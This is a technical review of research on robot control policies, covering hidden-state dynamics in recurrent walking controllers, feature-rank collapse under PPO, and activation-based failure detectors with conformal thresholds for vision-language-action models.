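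In another experiment, the researchers shifted the hidden state while the robot walked. The state normally follows a loop that lies mostly in one plane. A shift along the loop changed the timing of the gait, but a shift at right angles to it had almost no effect. In both cases the state returned to normal in less than half a gait cycle. When they set the hidden state to zero, the fragile robot kept walking, which suggests that it relied more on its sensors and less on its memory. The robust controller may use its memory to track accelerations that the sensors don't measure, but Rush and colleagues say this needs further analysis.

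The 20,400 trials measure precisely how robust these particular networks are. They don't show how often fragile networks have more fixed points, because only one network of each kind was trained. If the two properties were unrelated, the more robust of two networks would still have fewer fixed points about half the time. With five networks of each kind, there would be only a 1 in 252 chance that every fragile network had more fixed points than every robust one. Even that result wouldn't show that one property causes the other, since the longer training window could produce both the robustness and the simpler structure. A better test would compare networks that were trained the same way but ended up with different fixed points.

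The loop itself doesn't distinguish robust from fragile controllers. Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, pushed a similar simulated robot and found that its hidden state returned to the loop within one or two gait cycles. This makes the loop a stable limit cycle, at least for a push of that size. But that controller was trained with a four-step window, like the fragile one. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that such cycles consistently emerge in fully trained recurrent policies. For diagnosis, it would be more useful to know how large a disturbance can be before the hidden state fails to return to the cycle, and by what factor a deviation shrinks per gait cycle.

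The 2023 paper also measured tangling, a possible warning sign borrowed from neuroscience. With x_t as the activations at time t and ẋ_t as their rate of change, it is

Q(t) = max over t′ of ‖ẋ_t − ẋ_t′‖² / (‖x_t − x_t′‖² + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The value is high if the network passes through nearly the same state at two moments but moves on in different directions, so that a little noise could send it the wrong way. The hidden states were less tangled than the motor commands. However, this compares two parts of one controller, and whether fragile controllers are more tangled than robust ones remains to be tested.

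### Erasing and reading a controller's memory

*Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The network has 3,609 hidden units, which carry labels from a map of the fly nervous system. It walked successfully in 19 of 21 combinations of terrain and speed. When the researchers erased its memory by setting the hidden state to zero before every step, it failed in all 21, and no run lasted longer than 1.3 seconds.

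So this controller depends on its hidden state, whereas the fragile quadruped could walk without its own. Depending on memory is therefore not a sign of fragility. The experiment also doesn't quite show that the humanoid needs information about the past. Its hidden state follows

h_{t+1} = (1 − α) h_t + α ReLU(h_t W + u_t B + b),

where α lies between 0.15 and 0.71 depending on the unit, and the motor commands are a linear function of h_{t+1}. Setting h_t to zero leaves only the second term, which α scales down. Under a steady input, even a unit with nothing worth remembering would then reach only 15% to 71% of its usual value. The robot may have fallen because its commands were too weak. Replacing the hidden state with its average over the gait, instead of zero, would help to separate the two explanations.

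Guan and colleagues also found that the controller's branch for depth images had no effect in their tests. Its output was zero in all 37,785 steps of the normal runs, which used a blank depth image. Replacing the depth input with simple artificial patterns at 252 recorded moments never changed the action. A real depth image might still activate the branch.

A controller can also be blind by design and infer the terrain from how the robot's body responds. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such a policy for a humanoid in *SleepWalking*. During training, a decoder attached to the policy's internal state predicts the robot's velocity, its sensor readings and the terrain heights at the next step. The deployed robot doesn't use the decoder. The researchers then fitted linear probes to the last layer before the action to predict both the true quantities and the decoder's estimates. The table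 shows R², which is 1 if the prediction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average.

| Quantity | R² for the true value | R² for the decoder's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Previous action | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Body's linear velocity | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Slope of the ground ahead | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Terrain heights | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Joint velocities | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Body's angular velocity | 0.46 | 0.59 |

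The activations just before the action match the policy's own estimates better than they match reality, so an error in an estimate can persist almost to the motor command. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the decoded slope is 10° when the robot's foot first hits a stair, although the true slope is about 17°. The decoded slope then rises to more than 28° over the next 0.4 seconds and approaches the true value only about a second after the collision. If the robot stumbled in that second, the wrong slope estimate would be a plausible cause.

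The policy receives the angular velocity directly from a sensor, yet less than half of its variance is linearly readable before the action. The controller may not need the rest. Pan and colleagues didn't compare falls with successful runs or alter the encoded slope, so we don't know which errors, if any, make the robot fall.

### Feature rank and collapse in training

Most walking controllers learn through proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The current policy collects a batch of experience, and the algorithm makes several passes over it, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The improved policy then collects a new batch. PPO limits each update by clipping, where an example stops contributing once the probability of its action has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. As the policy improves, it reaches new situations, so its training data keep changing.

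Some networks gradually lose this ability to learn. One way to look for the cause is to measure feature rank, the number of independent directions that the activations of the last hidden layer use. Researchers stack these activations for N observations into a matrix with N rows, whose singular values show how strongly the activations vary along each direction. The feature rank is the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values make up at least 99% of the total. For example, singular values of 10, 3, 1 and 0.5 have squares of 100, 9, 1 and 0.25. The first two squares make up 98.9% of the total and the first three 99.8%, so the rank is 3. If the rank falls to 1, the activations for all observations lie close to a single line, and the last layer can hardly treat different situations differently.

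The evidence on feature rank began outside robotics. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn to play Atari games by predicting future reward, and used a slightly different definition of rank. Agents with a low rank scored poorly on hard games. One agent learned a version of Pong only after its rank recovered from a collapse. Other agents played badly despite a high rank, so a sufficient rank seems necessary for learning but doesn't guarantee it.

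Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, found the same kind of decline in PPO. They trained policies on six Atari games and on four bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator (an ant, a half-cheetah, a humanoid and a hopper), with two types of network for each body. The policy's feature rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of body and network. Performance collapsed in three of the games and for three of the four bodies, and it collapsed sooner when training made more passes over each batch. In the collapsed policies, the neurons of the last hidden layer were inactive, so the network produced the same nearly random distribution of actions in every situation. By then the network had also become much worse at learning new targets, so further training didn't restore its performance.

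Clipping should prevent such large changes, but it checks each example separately, so it relies on an update for one situation having little effect on others. Moalla and colleagues use a simple model to show why this fails at low rank. Suppose the last hidden layer has only one active neuron, whose value is 1 in situation x and 2 in situation y. The policy chooses between two actions, each with probability 0.5, and the first action has turned out well in both situations. With a limit of 20%, clipping should stop the first action's probability at 0.6. The probability reaches 0.6 first in y, which then stops contributing to the update. But updates from x keep raising the shared weight until the probability in x is also 0.6, and by then the probability in y has risen past the limit to 0.69. Larger violations can damage the activations further.

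To test this account, the researchers added a penalty to the training objective,

‖φ_new(s) − φ_old(s)‖²,

where φ(s) is the input to the last hidden layer's activation function in situation s, before and after the update. The penalty, which they call proximal feature optimisation or PFO, thus limits how far the network's internal values can move in an update, as clipping is meant to do for its outputs. In two Atari games where policies had been collapsing, the rank went up, fewer neurons were inactive, the violations of the limit shrank and the collapses stopped.

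This is better evidence than a correlation, but PFO changes several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the rank as the cause. Moalla and colleagues also found the link between rank and violations only near the collapse, with no significant relation among policies with healthy ranks. Their networks were small and lacked the normalisation layers that many newer designs include.

### Feature rank in robot policies

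In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effects in walking controllers for two four-legged robots, Spot and ANYmal-D, and a humanoid, the Unitree H1. They compared plain networks with SimBa, a design that adds normalisation and shortcut connections between layers. Their measure, the effective rank, is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to 1. The effective rank in the example above is 2.4 instead of 3, so only trends are comparable with the earlier work.

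Moalla and colleagues hastened the collapse by increasing the number of passes over each batch. When the number of passes was doubled from five to ten for Spot, the rank rose in all five network configurations, in one case from 97 to 124. The reward for a regular trot stayed about the same or fell, so a rising rank doesn't prove that a policy is improving. The comparison covers 1,000 training updates, and a collapse might come later.

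The usual way of training walking robots may already prevent much of the problem. Tommaselli and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots in parallel. According to *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025), larger batches from parallel simulations reduce both collapse and the number of inactive neurons in PPO.

PFO was also tried on robots. The table gives averages over five training runs for one SimBa network on flat ground, without and with the penalty.

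| Robot | Effective rank | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spot | 70.2 → 110.4 | 371.0 → 376.3 |
| ANYmal-D | 66.9 → 123.0 | 24.12 → 24.31 |
| Unitree H1 | 66.7 → 91.7 | 35.33 → 34.27 |

The rank rose by between 37% and 84%, but the reward changed by no more than 3%, and for the H1 it went down. None of these policies was collapsing, so this doesn't contradict the Atari result, but it suggests that raising the rank of a healthy policy achieves little. A very low rank did coincide with poor walking in one case. With the shortcut connections removed from the same network, the rank on Spot fell from 79.2 to 6.4 and the reward from 360.5 to 255.6, though this was a single training run.

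A single number for the whole gait may also hide differences between its phases. Tommaselli and colleagues computed a second rank, from the matrix describing how each motor command responds to small changes in each observation. Averaged over all moments, this rank was almost the same for SimBa and the plain networks (9.77 and 9.85). But it was higher with at most one foot on the ground than with at least three, by 1.36 in SimBa and 0.11 in the plain networks. All 15 SimBa policies had a larger difference than any of the 15 plain ones. This is much stronger statistical support than comparing two networks can give, but it shows a difference between network designs, not between stable and unstable controllers.

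The difference is a doubtful sign of a healthy controller. With ten passes, the largest plain network developed a difference of 1.24, close to SimBa's, while its trot reward fell from 8.45 to 7.35. The result also depends on how the observations are scaled, and it is not statistically significant when they are unscaled. SimBa policies moved more smoothly in simulation, but on the physical Spot, with five policies of each design, the difference in smoothness wasn't significant.

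Declines like those in the Atari games do appear when simulated robots train for a very long time or in changing conditions. In *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026), a simulated four-legged walker trained for 400 million steps. With ordinary training, the share of inactive neurons began rising faster after 200 to 300 million steps, around the time performance declined. Partially resetting neurons kept the share nearly flat and avoided the decline. *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the lower rewards of ordinary PPO on a simulated flying robot to a growing number of inactive neurons.

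*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on how random the actions are. Robot policies trained with PPO usually draw each action from a normal distribution, whose standard deviation σ tends to shrink as the policy becomes more certain. The paper proves that as σ shrinks, the curvature of the training objective grows in some directions in proportion to 1/σ². Halving σ quadruples that curvature, so a previously safe learning rate may become too high. This can't explain the collapsed policies that Moalla and colleagues describe, because those policies' actions were highly random. If a robot's actions have become almost deterministic, it would be worth checking σ before attributing the failure to the rank.

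Policies that learn from demonstrations have fixed targets, which removes one source of the problem. *JEPA Policy* (2026) examined 42 training runs of imitation policies and found no complete collapse. One of its methods also trains the network to predict its own future activations. Removing the part of the objective that rewards correct actions, and keeping only this prediction, reduced the effective rank from 181 to 24, out of a possible 384. Constant activations are easy to predict, so training needs something besides prediction to keep them varied.

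In vision-language-action models, "collapse" often means damage to what the model learned before robot training. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) plotted activations for cups, bottles and knives, and found that the three groups overlapped in OpenVLA but stayed apart in two vision-language models that had no robot training. The plots are two-dimensional, which can distort distances, and the paper treats them as qualitative evidence.

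In *Relational Spatial Alignment for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the rank of OpenVLA's activations. They were teaching the model about depth and distance by training its activations to resemble those of a network trained on 3D scenes. Matching the activations directly lowered their rank, so the researchers developed RIGID, which matches only the relations between different parts of the image. They then added a term to each method's training objective to push the rank in the opposite direction, and tested the models on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered camera views, lighting and other conditions.

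| Method | Effective rank | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | 248.0 | 72.9% |
| Direct matching, rank raised | 258.8 | 78.6% |
| RIGID, rank lowered | 278.5 | 80.8% |
| RIGID | 306.3 | 85.2% |

Success rises with rank across all four models. Raising the rank by 10.8 increased success by 5.7 points, but lowering it by 27.8 reduced success by only 4.4 points. Zhu and colleagues caution that the terms they added may have affected training in other ways, so they don't attribute the changes to rank alone.

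## Detectors trained on activations from failed and successful attempts

Several groups have used failure detectors that read a policy's activations while the robot moves. These detectors are meant to show whether the current attempt is about to fail and when it started to go wrong. Fixed points and feature rank don't show this because they describe a controller as a whole.

Researchers build these detectors by running the policy many times, recording its activations and labeling each attempt as a success or a failure. They then fit a small model that computes a failure score from the activations, and choose a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm.

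### How SAFE works

Most earlier detectors needed separate training for every task. The detector in *SAFE* is trained on several tasks at once and must then work on tasks it wasn't trained on. Gu and colleagues tested it on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens.

The idea came from a plot in which π0-FAST's failed attempts at different LIBERO-10 tasks end up in one region, which the paper calls the "failure zone". They may end up together because π0-FAST mostly fails on this benchmark by making unstable movements that take the arm into odd positions and out of the camera's view, and images without an arm probably produce similar activations whatever the task. OpenVLA tends to freeze or shake in the middle of a task instead, and its failed attempts form many small clusters. For π0-FAST on a real arm, the plot doesn't clearly separate failures from successes,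 though a two-dimensional plot can hide a separation.

SAFE reads activations from the last layer before the policy converts them into actions. This layer produces several vectors per step, such as one for each action token in OpenVLA. SAFE reduces them to a single vector e_t by taking the first, the last or the average, whichever works best on held-out attempts at the training tasks.

There are two versions of the detector. In the first, a two-layer network g (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) turns each vector into one number, a sigmoid function σ squeezes this number to between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total:

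s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

After t steps the score lies between 0 and t. With y_i = 1 for a failed attempt and 0 for a successful one, training minimises

L = Σ_i [ y_i Σ_t (t − s_t) + (1 − y_i) Σ_t s_t ],

which pushes the score towards t in failed attempts and towards 0 in successful ones.

The other version uses an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 at every step, and its loss is the usual one for yes-or-no predictions:

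L = −Σ_i Σ_t [ y_i log s_t + (1 − y_i) log(1 − s_t) ].

Either version trains in under a minute and adds less than a millisecond per step.

Both losses apply the outcome of the whole attempt to every step, although the first steps of a failed attempt often look normal. The MLP version also gives the early steps the most weight, because each step's output is included in every score from that step onward. In an attempt of 200 steps, the first step's output enters the loss 200 times, while the last step's output enters once.

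In LIBERO, the simulator stops as soon as the robot succeeds, but a failed attempt runs until the time limit, so a detector could separate the two perfectly just by counting steps. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues cut every attempt at a task to the length of the shortest one before computing the AUROC. This makes the comparison fair, but the score doesn't count the detection of failures that begin after the cutoff.

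### Results on tasks the detector has not seen

For each policy on LIBERO-10, the researchers collected 50 attempts at each of the ten tasks and reserved three random tasks as unseen. They trained the detectors on 60% of the attempts at the other seven. They also used SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real robot set-ups, and reserved one of four tasks as unseen for each of two robots. The table gives the AUROC on unseen tasks in per cent, averaged over three random splits of the tasks.

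| Policy and benchmark | SAFE (MLP) | SAFE (LSTM) | Nearest neighbours | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 69.5 | 65.4 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 80.4 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 85.3 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 73.3 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 75.2 |
| π0 (reproduction), SimplerEnv | 84.8 | 80.1 | 71.3 | 74.7 |
| Average | 78.0 | 77.0 | 73.9 | – |

The nearest-neighbour method is the best simple distance measure on average. It stores the activations from training and scores a new activation by its distance to the closest ones from successes minus its distance to the closest ones from failures. With π0-FAST, it slightly beats both versions of SAFE, but STAC does best, and it compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks instead of using activations. With π0 on LIBERO-10, the best signal is how much the gripper command varies when the policy generates ten alternative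 actions.

Most of SAFE's average lead comes from SimplerEnv. Over the three LIBERO-10 rows, the MLP version averages 75.7 and nearest neighbours 74.8. In SimplerEnv, each split tests only one unseen task per robot, and the standard deviations are large (8 points for the MLP and 12 for nearest neighbours). On seen tasks, all three methods average within a point of each other. The results are therefore good evidence that the activations contain information about failure that carries over between tasks, but weaker evidence that a trained detector is needed to extract it. For OpenVLA, several measures of the policy's confidence based on token probabilities scored only 50 to 54, so they are no substitute for the activations.

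Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks on a real Franka arm running π0-FAST. The MLP version scored 86.8 on seen tasks but only 64.2 on the three unseen ones. The nearest-neighbour method fell from 80.4 to 60.3, and the LSTM version scored lower still on the unseen tasks, at 58.7. The researchers suspect that failures at these more varied tasks have less in common.

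### Which steps count as failure

If a robot reaches for a bowl normally for five seconds and then knocks it over, SAFE's training labels mark all five seconds as failure. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) argues that such labels blur the boundary between normal and failing behaviour, and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues) makes a similar criticism. The labels may also teach a detector to recognise difficult set-ups. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, SAFE could predict 40% of the failures after the first timestep. By then the policy has processed little more than the starting scene and the instruction, so the detector can hardly be responding to a mistake.

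Ma and colleagues instead watched recordings frame by frame and marked the failure onset, the step at which the robot first clearly deviates from its task. Every step from there on counts as failure and every earlier step as normal. If the robot recovers, only the steps between the onset and the recovery count as failure. They scored the detectors against these labels. Such labelling takes a lot of work, so their method needs it in training for only 15% of the attempts at the training tasks. They first trained the detector on labels computed automatically from how much the policy's successive action chunks disagree and how large the movements are. They then trained it further on hand labels for the attempts it was least certain about.

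The detector was trained on three LIBERO-10 tasks and scored on how well it separated failing from normal steps in the other seven. With π0, its AUROC was 90.5, compared with 76.6 for SAFE. The gap was smaller with π0-FAST (85.8 and 81.9), and with OpenVLA the detector did not improve on SAFE (66.5 and 67.7). Ma and colleagues suggest that the method suits OpenVLA less well because OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, leaving no overlapping chunks to compare. The LIBERO trap can also inflate scores for single steps, because the latest steps occur only in failed attempts.

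The automatic labels are poor by themselves. With π0 they gave an AUROC of 30.7, so the detector usually scored failing steps lower than normal ones. One likely reason is that large movements raise the automatic score, which makes a stalled robot look normal. Hand labels for 15% of the attempts gave 61.8 alone and 78.3 when combined with training on the automatic labels. Hand-labeling the most uncertain attempts instead of random ones raised the 78.3 to 90.5. The benefit from such misleading labels is a little surprising, and these scores are averages over only three training runs.

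In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a detector called VLA-TuG. For each failed attempt, they label every step up to the onset of failure as failure and leave the later steps out of training. They reason that a detector trained on what follows a mistake learns to recognize attempts that have already failed rather than ones that are about to fail.

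They tested this on π0.5 and on GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, with 3,180 simulated attempts. A Gemini model watched the videos and marked the type of each failure and its onset, at a cost of about one cent per failed attempt. The onset is the moment when the responsible mistake becomes visible or, if there is no single mistake, when a person would step in. (It need not be the point of no return, after which the policy can hardly ever still complete the task.)

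VLA-TuG uses activations from a layer of the vision-language model rather than the policy's last layer. It averages the tokens for each camera and for the instruction, and passes the three averages to an LSTM. The detector could therefore pick up a fault in the later part of the policy, which generates the actions, only through the fault's effect on the next images.

The researchers trained the same network with four kinds of labels and tested it on LIBERO-X, a harder benchmark related to LIBERO. They measured the share of failures that the detector flags at or before their onset, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Raising alarms at random at the start of attempts would score 20%.

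| Steps of a failed attempt labelled as failure | New task | New combination of familiar elements | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps up to the onset, later ones left out | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Only the last 2.4 seconds before the onset, later ones left out | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| All steps, as in SAFE | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| The last 2.4 seconds before the onset and everything after it | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

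The choice of labels matters little for new tasks that resemble the training tasks, but it matters a lot for new skills, such as pressing a button when no training task involved buttons. The best labels still mark the normal early steps of a failed attempt as failure, which Ma and colleagues object to. For early warnings, the steps after the failure begins seem to do more harm than these early steps.

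FailureSpot's labels are closest to the bottom row, and Podolinsky and colleagues' reimplementation of it scored between 19.6 and 26.2 on these three tests. These scores don't show that its labels are wrong, because FailureSpot trains a detector to recognise that a robot is currently failing, while this measure counts only alarms that come no later than the onset. Labels for individual steps are the more natural choice for finding when a fault began in a recording.

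VLA-TuG's advantage over SAFE is also clearest for new skills, where it scored 39.0 and the better version of SAFE scored 30.1. For new combinations the scores were nearly equal (47.0 for VLA-TuG and 46.2 for SAFE), and for new tasks SAFE was slightly ahead (42.3 to 40.2). In a separate set of 399 attempts on a real arm, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 on unseen tasks and SAFE scored 25.1. Both scores are close to the 20 expected from random alarms, and SAFE scored higher than VLA-TuG when the researchers moved the onset times one second later.

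### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold that limits the false-alarm rate. In the simplest version, a researcher sets aside 19 successful attempts, records the highest failure score in each, and uses the 18th smallest of these scores as the threshold. A new successful attempt triggers a false alarm only if its highest score exceeds the threshold, so that it ranks 19th or 20th among the 20 attempts, from lowest to highest. If every rank is equally likely, the probability of this is 2/20, or 10%. In general, with n attempts set aside and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

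SAFE uses a threshold that changes over time, δ_t = μ_t + h_t. Here μ_t is the average score of the successful calibration attempts at step t, and h_t is a margin wide enough that a new successful attempt stays below the threshold at every step with probability 1 − α. A changing threshold suits the MLP version of SAFE, whose score can only rise during an attempt.

The guarantee assumes that the new attempt is exchangeable with the calibration attempts, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. This is reasonable for further attempts at the same tasks under the same conditions, but a new task violates the assumption. If a researcher calibrates the detector on bowls and the robot then has to fold a cloth, the unfamiliar activations may give even successful attempts a high score. Every new attempt would then rank 20th out of 20, and the false-alarm rate would be 100% instead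 of 10%. The scores could also all be low, and the detector would then raise few false alarms but miss many failures.

Even for familiar tasks, the guarantee covers only the average false alarm rate, so a rate of 10% could mean no false alarms on nine tasks and a false alarm on every successful attempt at the tenth. It also covers only successful attempts, so a useless detector that assigns random scores would satisfy it.

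On unseen tasks, SAFE's false-alarm rate was close to the target on two of five benchmarks and above it on the other three. Changes to familiar tasks also cause problems. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. On a real arm running π0, SAFE averaged 0.41 over a range of thresholds, whereas declaring every attempt a failure would have scored 0.73. Adding deliberately altered scenes and instructions to the training and calibration data raised SAFE's score to 0.54, still below that baseline. With π0-FAST, the same additions raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. *SAFECAST* notes that its method doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

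### Limiting missed failures as well

Podolinsky and colleagues set both a maximum false-alarm rate α and a minimum share β of failures that the detector must flag by the onset. They choose the threshold with a procedure from *Learn then Test* (2021), which treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that such methods work regardless of how well the underlying model fits.

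For each candidate, the procedure assumes that the threshold fails to meet a target, and accepts it only if the calibration data make this very unlikely. The overall chance of accepting any bad threshold must stay below 10%. The procedure divides this allowance equally among 40 starting points in the list of candidates, so each test has to pass at 0.25%. If α is 20% and there are 80 successful calibration attempts, a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would give 16 false alarms on average. The probability of six or fewer is only 0.18%, while the probability of seven or fewer is 0.53%, which is above the 0.25% limit. The procedure therefore accepts a threshold only if it causes at most six false alarms, or 7.5%, and passes the same kind of test for missed failures. If no threshold passes both tests, it returns none.

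They ran this 14 times on LIBERO-X with different training and test data. On seen tasks, both targets were met in every run that produced a threshold. The table shows the results on unseen tasks, with the simple conformal threshold for comparison.

| Maximum false alarms | Minimum early detections | Runs with a threshold | False-alarm target held | Early-detection target held | False-alarm target held, conformal |
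|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 14 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 14 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 14 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 14 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 14 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 14 |

No run produced a threshold when false alarms were limited to 10%. The new procedure has no formal guarantee on unseen tasks either, because it also assumes exchangeability. Its results leave out the runs in which the detector was too weak to pass, whereas the conformal column includes all 14. Six of the 14 runs use only two sets of unseen tasks between them, so these proportions are rough.

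The targets hold more often mainly because the procedure leaves a wide safety margin. With a 20% limit, the actual false-alarm rate was 10.4% on seen tasks and 15.5% on unseen ones, where the detector caught 37.0% of failures by the onset. The simple conformal method with a 10% limit performed almost the same on unseen tasks, with a 15.6% false-alarm rate and 35.3% of failures caught by the onset. So a cautious user could get much the same result by setting a stricter limit with the simpler method. The newer procedure adds an explicit target for catching failures and an indication before deployment when the detector can't meet it.

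The two targets also give a lower bound on the share of alarms that are correct. If a fraction p of attempts fail, this share is at least

pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

With α = 20% and β = 35%, the bound is 71% on LIBERO-X, where about 58% of attempts failed. For a policy that fails in only 10% of attempts, the bound drops to 16%. A detector that looks trustworthy on a benchmark where most attempts fail could therefore be wrong most of the times it interrupts a good policy.

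### From an alarm to a type of failure

VLA-TuG has a second output that makes its alarms more useful for diagnosis by assigning each failure to one of ten types, such as a failed grasp, the wrong object or no progress. Podolinsky and colleagues merged the rare types for scoring, which left seven in LIBERO-X and five on the real robot. They weighted each type equally, so always naming the most common one scores no better than guessing. The table gives the accuracy at the first alarm on unseen tasks.

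| Test | First guess correct | By chance | Correct type among top three | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-X, new task | 25.5% | 14.3% | 59.9% | 42.9% |
| LIBERO-X, new combination | 22.6% | 14.3% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 20.3% | 14.3% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| Real robot | 21.7% | 20.0% | 70.4% | 60.0% |

In simulation, the first guess is right about 20% to 25% of the time, modestly better than chance. On the real robot, it is about as accurate as chance. Giving the detector the true onset instead of letting it use its own alarm lowered its real-robot accuracy to 12.1%, so mistimed alarms don't explain the poor result. The first guess was more accurate on seen tasks, at 34% to 36% in simulation and 54% on the real robot.

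Even a correct failure type describes only what a person would see on the video. For example, "failed grasp" covers both a gripper that went to the wrong position and one that closed too early. Telling these apart requires more specific signals.

Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for signals of failure in π0.5. They recorded the activations of its action expert and its attention to different parts of the image during LIBERO attempts. They trained probes to read the direction of movement and the gripper's state from the activations, then checked which measurements predicted failure. The direction probe's confidence was the strongest predictor. Measures of attention also predicted failure, while the gripper probes were weaker predictors.

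Yang and Mokalla also trained probes on random labels and found that meaningful direction labels were important for the signal. This suggests that the result reflects how the policy represents its movement, rather than activations being generally unusual in failed attempts. However, the measurements summarise a whole attempt, including what happened after the mistake, so the unusual direction signal could be a consequence of the failure.

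## How early, specific and transferable the warnings are

A detector can score well without picking up anything about the cause of a failure. It may only be responding to a bowl that is already on the floor, or to a task the robot usually fails. To judge a high score, we need to know when the alarms came, what else could have triggered them, and whether the detector still works under conditions it wasn't trained on.

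### A probe with an AUROC of 0.972

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle. This reduced the success rate from 57% to 17% on five LIBERO-10 tasks with 20 attempts each. They then trained a linear probe on layer 16's activations, which separated the last 15 steps before a failure from other steps within failed attempts with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the policy's actions changed when the image moved slightly scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

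The attempts used to fit the probe and those used to test it had the same tasks, starting states and random seed. The seed also determined how the image was disturbed at each step. The test attempts therefore largely repeated the training attempts, and a probe could score well by memorising what the scene looked like shortly before each failure. Splitting the data by attempt doesn't solve this if the test set contains a near copy of every training attempt. Mahato and Ren acknowledge the problem and don't claim to predict failures in new attempts. They propose a stricter test with new starting states, and separate tests for new seeds, tasks and disturbances.

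The failure times raise another doubt. A rule set them at the first wrong grasp, drop or stall, or at the time limit if none occurred. A stall counts as a failure once the distance to the target has shrunk by less than 0.015 units over 25 steps. The 15 steps before that moment all fall within the stall, so a probe that flags them is detecting that the robot has already stopped making progress.

The AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare the steps before a failure are. At most 16 steps per failed attempt count as positive, and attempts can last hundreds of steps. The probe's average precision was 0.352, so only about a third of the steps it flagged were positive, averaged over thresholds.

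Without refitting, the probe scored 0.689 on failed attempts with camera jitter, in which the image shifts around, and its average precision fell to 0.062. Much of the original score was therefore probably specific to the covered images or to the repeated attempts. The remaining signal suggests that the probe doesn't respond only to the black rectangle, although jitter also leaves black strips at the edges of the image. A third disturbance, changing the colours, caused no failures in 100 attempts, so it couldn't be used to test the probe.

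The probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed attempt. Some were inevitable, because Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5% of the steps in these same attempts would exceed it. Some may also have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43% of the time even with a clear view. But a person who gets three warnings per attempt will soon start ignoring them.

### Locating the point of no return

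An early warning is most useful while the attempt can still succeed. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) estimated when success stops being possible. They ran OpenVLA on all ten LIBERO-10 tasks, from 50 starting states per task, and saved the full simulator state throughout each attempt. Of the 500 attempts, 51.6% succeeded. They kept 95 attempts for testing, 51 of which were failures.

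To check whether a failing attempt could still succeed from a given step, they restored the simulator to that step and let the policy continue four times. Restoring the simulator was enough because OpenVLA has no memory of earlier steps. In the original attempts, OpenVLA always chose the most probable action token. Doing so again would have repeated the same failure, so in the continuations it sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

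The point of no return is the earliest checkpoint from which the estimated chance of success stays at or below 10%. With four continuations per checkpoint, the estimate is that low only when none succeed. For example, if the continuations from steps 100, 140, 180 and 220 succeed three, one, zero and zero times, the point of no return is step 180.

This estimate is rough, because four continuations from a state where the policy would succeed 30% of the time will still all fail with probability 0.7⁴ = 24%. The time limit also affects the estimate. With 200 steps left, about a fifth of the continuations succeeded, but with fewer than 100 left almost none did, whatever the state of the scene, so Rogers and colleagues excluded points of no return after step 420. The random choice of actions can also change the result. In one attempt the arm was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about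 step 207, but it shook free in some continuations, so the measured point of no return came later.

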